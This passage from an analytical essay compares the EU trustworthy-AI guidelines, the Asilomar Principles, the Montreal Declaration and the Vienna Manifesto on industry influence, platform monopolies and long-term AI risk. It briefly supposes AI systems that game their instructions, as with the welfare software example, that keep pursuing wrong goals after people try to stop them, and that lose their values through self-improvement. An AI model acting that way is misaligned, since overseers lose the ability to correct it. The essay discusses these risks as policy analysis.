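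The topics stayed in the text. The public draft of December 2018 already listed all four under the milder heading "critical concerns" and noted that members disagreed about them. The final version kept a list of such concerns and, as Smuha points out, added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. Metzinger conceded in slides for the European Parliament that some cases can have no ethically acceptable trade-off. But with a red line against scoring citizens, a company would have known from the outset not to build such a system. Under the final text, the company has to conclude for itself that its product violates human dignity, and by then it will probably have spent money on the product.

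In the same slides, Metzinger accused the process of ethics washing. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy, and described it as a story for developing future markets. He also called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared this mixed verdict. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that did not make it into the final version, and he also quoted Metzinger's view that the guidelines' legal anchoring in European values was "excellent".

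Smuha gives the fullest reply: the group worked by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views, and even Metzinger signed the text. Smuha also says that divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder groups. Smuha's examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, not the red lines, but Bergmann's role supports the point, since he worked for a company. Köszegi, the member from TU Wien, described the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional", but remained committed to the idea of trustworthy AI, which Metzinger dismissed.

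Smuha's defence is weaker than it seems. Consensus favours those who want something left out, because a few determined members can hold up a text until the others give way. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of red lines could not have won one against a united half of the group. Metzinger's account of the removal is therefore plausible, although he was on the losing side and Digitaleurope has not given its own account.

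The guidelines did not prevent legislation but may have delayed it, though the evidence is mixed. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018, for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time, which gave companies some extra months without new rules. In June 2019, however, the same group recommended exploring binding regulation of the critical concerns. The AI Act later banned some social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police, though it exempts military systems.

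By 2020 Metzinger was criticising the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had published its White Paper on AI, a plan for future policy, without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of the contents from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". If so, a public authority can use ethics for show without help from industry. The two also had interests of their own. They regretted that the Commission had ignored a proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and Metzinger had earlier asked for 12.5% of the planned investment to go to a European ethics hub and a network across universities.

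### The people who wrote the other texts

The Vienna Manifesto lists no author with a company affiliation, which probably made it easier to attack monopolies. It criticizes its authors' own employers less. Its principle on universities does not mention technology companies that pay for academic research. Prem reports that industry has begun to adopt digital humanism and to reinterpret it, mostly as human-centric interfaces and inclusivity. Companies find its calls for limits on their power harder to embrace, so they could use the humanist label for ethics washing too.

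At Asilomar, AI researchers and technology leaders wrote principles for their own field. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Under the 90% rule, a fairly small number of people from companies could have blocked a principle on monopolies if anyone had proposed one. Company involvement also has a benefit, since critics can hold Hassabis to principle 23, which he signed, whereas no head of a technology monopoly ever agreed to the Vienna Manifesto's fourth principle.

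Several clauses in the Montreal Declaration seem to draw on the experience of using digital services. One gives people a right to disconnect in their private lives. Another, clause 3.6, forbids making access to digital services conditional on people giving up control of their personal data. That would rule out much of the business model of the free internet, and a group with 26 industry members would probably have removed it. The academic team still had ties to business, since one member, Bengio, had co-founded the company Element AI in 2016.

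### Monopolies, gatekeepers and AI companies

The EU has since intervened against large technology companies without having to prove that they are monopolies. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied since March 2024, covers "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission identifies them mainly by turnover and number of users. In April 2025 it imposed the first fines, €500 million on Apple for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and €200 million on Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their personal data and paying a subscription.

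Meta's offer also looks like a breach of Montreal's clause 3.6, whereas the Vienna principle on monopolies has little bearing on it. Apple's fine equalled about half a day of its worldwide revenue, and the Act permits structural remedies such as a break-up only after repeated violations. This falls short of the future that George Metakides, a former Commission official, offered students in *Digital Humanism*, the slides for a lecture in Vienna in July 2026: "Web Oligarchs broken up!" Metakides also reported a smaller success, a petition from the movement against weakening the EU's digital laws, which a committee of the European Parliament supported unanimously in July 2025 and the Commission answered favourably in 2026.

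Some digital humanists doubt that "monopoly" is the right concept. Prem cites a proposal by Staab (2019) to regard the internet giants as owners of markets. A monopolist in the usual sense is the only seller of a product and can raise its price. Apple and Amazon instead run markets in which other companies sell. They decide who gets in, what commission sellers pay and what information each side receives. Consumers may still see low prices, so an authority that looks only for inflated prices would find nothing wrong. The Apple case fits this description because the company was controlling what sellers could tell their own customers. There is another reason for doubt. In November 2025, a US court ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Read strictly, the Vienna principle would not apply to Meta in that market, although Facebook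 is an obvious example of the social media mentioned in the preamble.

The word "monopoly" fits AI companies even less well, because several of them compete to build the strongest models. But they depend on a few owners of computing power. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. In November 2025 the European Commission began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to Android.

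Such measures make it easier for more companies to compete, as the Vienna Manifesto recommends. They may also make it harder to follow Asilomar's principle 5, which asks teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. With more competitors, more teams would have to agree, and competition law limits what they may agree on.

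## How they treat long-term AI risk

The four texts differ most on long-term AI risk, the risk that much stronger AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. The Asilomar Principles treat it as a serious possibility that AI will become far more capable than it was in 2017, while the other three texts say little or nothing about this. The corner-cutting that Asilomar's principle 5 is meant to prevent would do the most harm if AI became that capable.

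### What the Asilomar Principles ask for

Asilomar Principle 19 states that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) puts the idea more strongly, explaining that until there is evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume that it has no limits and plan accordingly. Preparing for that extreme case goes beyond the principle itself, which only requires an open mind.

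Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the stronger version by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. If AI turns out weaker than that, Yampolskiy told Conn, "we will still be in great shape". But a longer encryption key takes little extra computing, while preparing for a machine that outthinks everyone takes money and attention from other problems. Dan Weld of the University of Washington raised this objection despite signing the principles. Weld thought principle 19 implied that superhuman AI was imminent, and worried more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported the principle for a different reason, that assumed limits might hold back AI's benefits. The 90% vote therefore doesn't show how many participants feared very capable AI.

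Asilomar Principle 20 adds that advanced AI could profoundly change "the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources to match. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a billion people has an expected toll of one million, so it would justify roughly as much effort as a disaster that was certain to kill one million. Someone can therefore think a catastrophe unlikely and still make preventing it a high priority. However, nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

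Asilomar Principle 10, on value alignment, calls for designers to be able to ensure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values throughout their operation. Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley told the Future of Life Institute that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". Suppose a city tells its welfare software to shorten the waiting list, and the software learns to reject applicants with complicated files because those take longest. The software has followed the instruction without achieving what the city wanted. An official can notice and correct this, but the long-term worry is about a system capable enough to keep pursuing the wrong goal after people try to stop it.

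Principle 22 covers systems that copy themselves and recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work. The principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for both kinds of system but doesn't specify the measures or who would check them, and it prohibits neither. Principle 23 likewise doesn't prohibit superintelligence but sets conditions on whom it should serve.

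### How the EU passage shrank

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence came close to the Asilomar position in its December 2018 draft. A sub-section on "potential longer-term concerns" opened with a notice that it had proved "highly controversial" among members. It gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, which could create large amounts of suffering and beings that might need rights. The second was artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgments and act on them, and could conflict with keeping humans responsible. The third was general AI that improves itself without supervision.

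According to a footnote, such a system might lose human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the goals survived the process. As a hypothetical example, if each generation had a 1% chance of passing on a seriously distorted goal, and nobody corrected the mistakes, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one would be about 37%. Supervision could improve those odds a great deal, so the word "unsupervised" matters in the draft.

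The group's argument resembled Asilomar's principle 21. It held that the scenarios might be very improbable but the harm could be very high, so it made sense to invest in reducing the uncertainty. The group admitted that nobody can compute a probability for the rarest events, which it called "black swans". This makes it hard to set priorities by expected impact, and is perhaps a reason to fund research first.

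The final version of the EU guidelines, published in April 2019, keeps one short paragraph that mentions possible long-term concerns and calls for regular assessment of them. The examples have moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Most of the earlier argument is gone, including the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values. Klöver and Fanta are wrong to report that the section "disappeared completely" and left only a hint in a footnote, since a paragraph remains in the main text. Metzinger, in the op-ed that Haggstrom quotes, wrote that the guidelines' real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

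Klöver and Fanta also report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They quote neither member and give no reason except that the passage went too far for some. Dignum and Floridi were both academics, so this dispute doesn't fit Metzinger's account of the red lines as a conflict between industry and ethicists. Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a defence of the guidelines from May 2019, does not mention the passage or any threat.

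Floridi's general reasons are well known, however. The essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* describes true AI as "utterly implausible". Floridi has argued that superintelligence is only logically possible, like many things nobody prepares for. Floridi also argues that rapid growth in computing proves little, because growth that looks exponential often slows and then stops, and that the whole debate draws attention away from real problems such as poverty and climate change. On this view, discussing self-improving AI in an official EU text would have lent authority to an implausible idea.

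Dignum's later work suggests a similar view, though it can't establish what Dignum thought in 2019. According to *The AI Paradox*, Kirkus Reviews' review of Dignum's 2026 book, Dignum argues that AI's limits remain stark beside the richness of human intelligence. Metzinger continued to raise the concern about consciousness, and in *Artificial suffering* (2021) he demanded a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

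### Caution in Montreal, silence in Vienna

The Montreal Declaration doesn't mention superintelligence, but some of its rules would be useful against it. Its eighth principle asks everyone involved in AI development to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible. Clause 8.1 calls for mechanisms to deal with dual-use research, which can both help and harm. Clause 8.3 requires tests before a system reaches the market and opens those tests to public authorities. Clause 8.5 asks businesses and public institutions in dangerous sectors to share the flaws they discover with the rest of the world.

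The Montreal Declaration calls it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety "and has a high probability of occurrence" (clause 8.2). The second condition excludes unlikely catastrophes, which Asilomar principle 21 was written to cover. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic would not meet the Montreal condition, but principle 21 would still require serious effort to reduce the risk. Clause 8.2 is also in tension with clause 5.10, under which AI research should remain open to all.

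The Vienna Manifesto contains nothing on long-term AI risk. The preamble of the TU Wien text says that for many tasks machines already surpass people in speed, precision "and even analytic deduction", but the manifesto draws no conclusion about what might follow if this trend continued.

There is a good case for the Manifesto's silence on long-term AI risk, because it addresses harms that were already happening. A paragraph on superintelligence would not help an applicant who has lost her housing support. Noema magazine published an argument in 2023 that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, manipulation and military misuse, and that work on those problems would also reduce the long-term risks. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* also points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are those building the systems, who may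 benefit if everyone thinks their products are nearly omnipotent.

Digital humanists also argue that people choose how technology develops. Prem describes their core claim as the belief that technology "is not a destiny", and borrows from Zuboff the idea that talk of inevitable progress hides the intentions of the companies behind it. Dignum made a similar argument in July 2026 in the Carnegie Council's *The Myth of AI Inevitability*, saying that AI reflects deliberate human decisions. But this argument supports concern about long-term risk at least as well as it supports silence about it, because people who decide what to build can choose whether to build something dangerous.

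Prem rejects a super-AI that makes people obsolete as alien to digital humanism, and reports that digital humanists also find it improbable. Prem gives no technical argument for the second claim, and the movement's values have no bearing on how likely such an AI is. Prem's targets are writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect machines to overtake humanity and largely welcome it. The Asilomar signatories wanted to keep such machines under control, so rejecting Moravec's enthusiasm does not address their concern about control.

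The movement has also addressed long-term risk more than its manifesto does. *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), an anthology edited by Hannes Werthner, Prem, Edward Lee and Carlo Ghezzi, includes a chapter by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a leading voice on AI risk. Russell argues that people can seldom specify a machine's objectives completely and correctly, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. In another chapter, "Are We Losing Control?", Lee, who co-wrote the Manifesto, compares technology to Darwinian evolution, with engineers as the source of mutations, and concludes that people control the outcome much less than they think. Prem accepts that people don't control every aspect of technology but argues that this doesn't mean they have no control, citing Lee's own comparison with the natural environment,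 which people shape through farming and breeding without fully controlling it. Even so, Lee's view is in some tension with the Manifesto's demand that people "must shape technologies", and it makes it easier to imagine a system that nobody intended.

### What happened to the assumptions of 2019

The Expert Group's draft assumed that "all current AI is still domain-specific" and that human engineers had to specify its targets precisely. That was reasonable in 2018 but no longer holds, because a single general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems and advises people on their health, often from a vague request.

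AI models are also completing longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year if it continued. The tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could run a welfare office for three working days. Growth has not flattened so far, though Floridi is right that growth curves can.

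*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is sceptical of long-term risk. It describes the models of its time as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and finds no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment in the record of 2023–2025. It also argues that talk of existential risk distracts from concentrated power. "Narrow" is now a poor description of current models, and the evidence on self-improvement has become mixed. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so it does help to build better AI, but people still decide what to train and what to release. This falls short of the unsupervised process in the EU draft, though that process looks much closer now than "the very distant future" in which the draft placed it.

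This weakens the most common reason for leaving out long-term risk, that the technology was too remote to discuss, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Prem's 2026 talk *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines* calls the Manifesto's diagnosis "still largely valid" although it predates generative AI. That is plausible for monopolies and surveillance, but the Manifesto offered no diagnosis of AI's capabilities.

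EU legislators have since returned to long-term risk, which the Expert Group had moved into a footnote. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025 the developers of such models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The possible risks listed in Recital 110 include losing control over whether models follow human intent and, in wording close to Asilomar's principle 22, models that copy themselves or train other models. Companies can use the July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code makes loss of control one of four risks they must always examine.

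These rules share a weakness with Montreal's clause 8.3 because both are tied to a system's release on the market. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, and Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses. If a lab used an unreleased model to build its successor, neither text might apply, even though Asilomar's principle 22 addresses this kind of recursive self-improvement.

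### From conditions to a ban

Principle 5 assumed that development teams could cooperate on safety by themselves, but in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal gives principle 22 the concrete measure it lacked, although he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only when safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

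A digital humanist has grounds for suspicion here, since the largest companies would help write rules that smaller rivals must follow. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is relevant to who should set the pace, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

The organisation behind the Asilomar Principles has gone further than any of these proposals. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The Asilomar Principles, by contrast, allowed development to continue under conditions that developers could largely judge for themselves. An Asia Times article by one signatory stressed that the statement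 called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the organisation had requested in 2023.

The statement also sounds more like the European and Canadian texts than the Asilomar Principles did. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement, lost civil liberties and the erosion of dignity and human control before human extinction, and the demand for public support would fit in the Montreal preamble. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* names Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the Montreal Declaration, among the signatories. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio refers readers to that declaration for the social harms of AI and then turns to the catastrophic ones. His example weakens the claim that concern about one kind of harm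 must displace concern about the other.

The statement's single sentence leaves out details that a ban would need. It doesn't define how capable AI must be to count as superintelligence, and that boundary will be hard to draw if models surpass humans in mathematics years before they do so in, say, running a company. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or who would stop a state that goes ahead. Scientists don't yet know whether goals survive many rounds of AI-led redesign, how long the present rate of progress will last, or whether a machine can be conscious. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, insists that the question of machine consciousness "will not go away".
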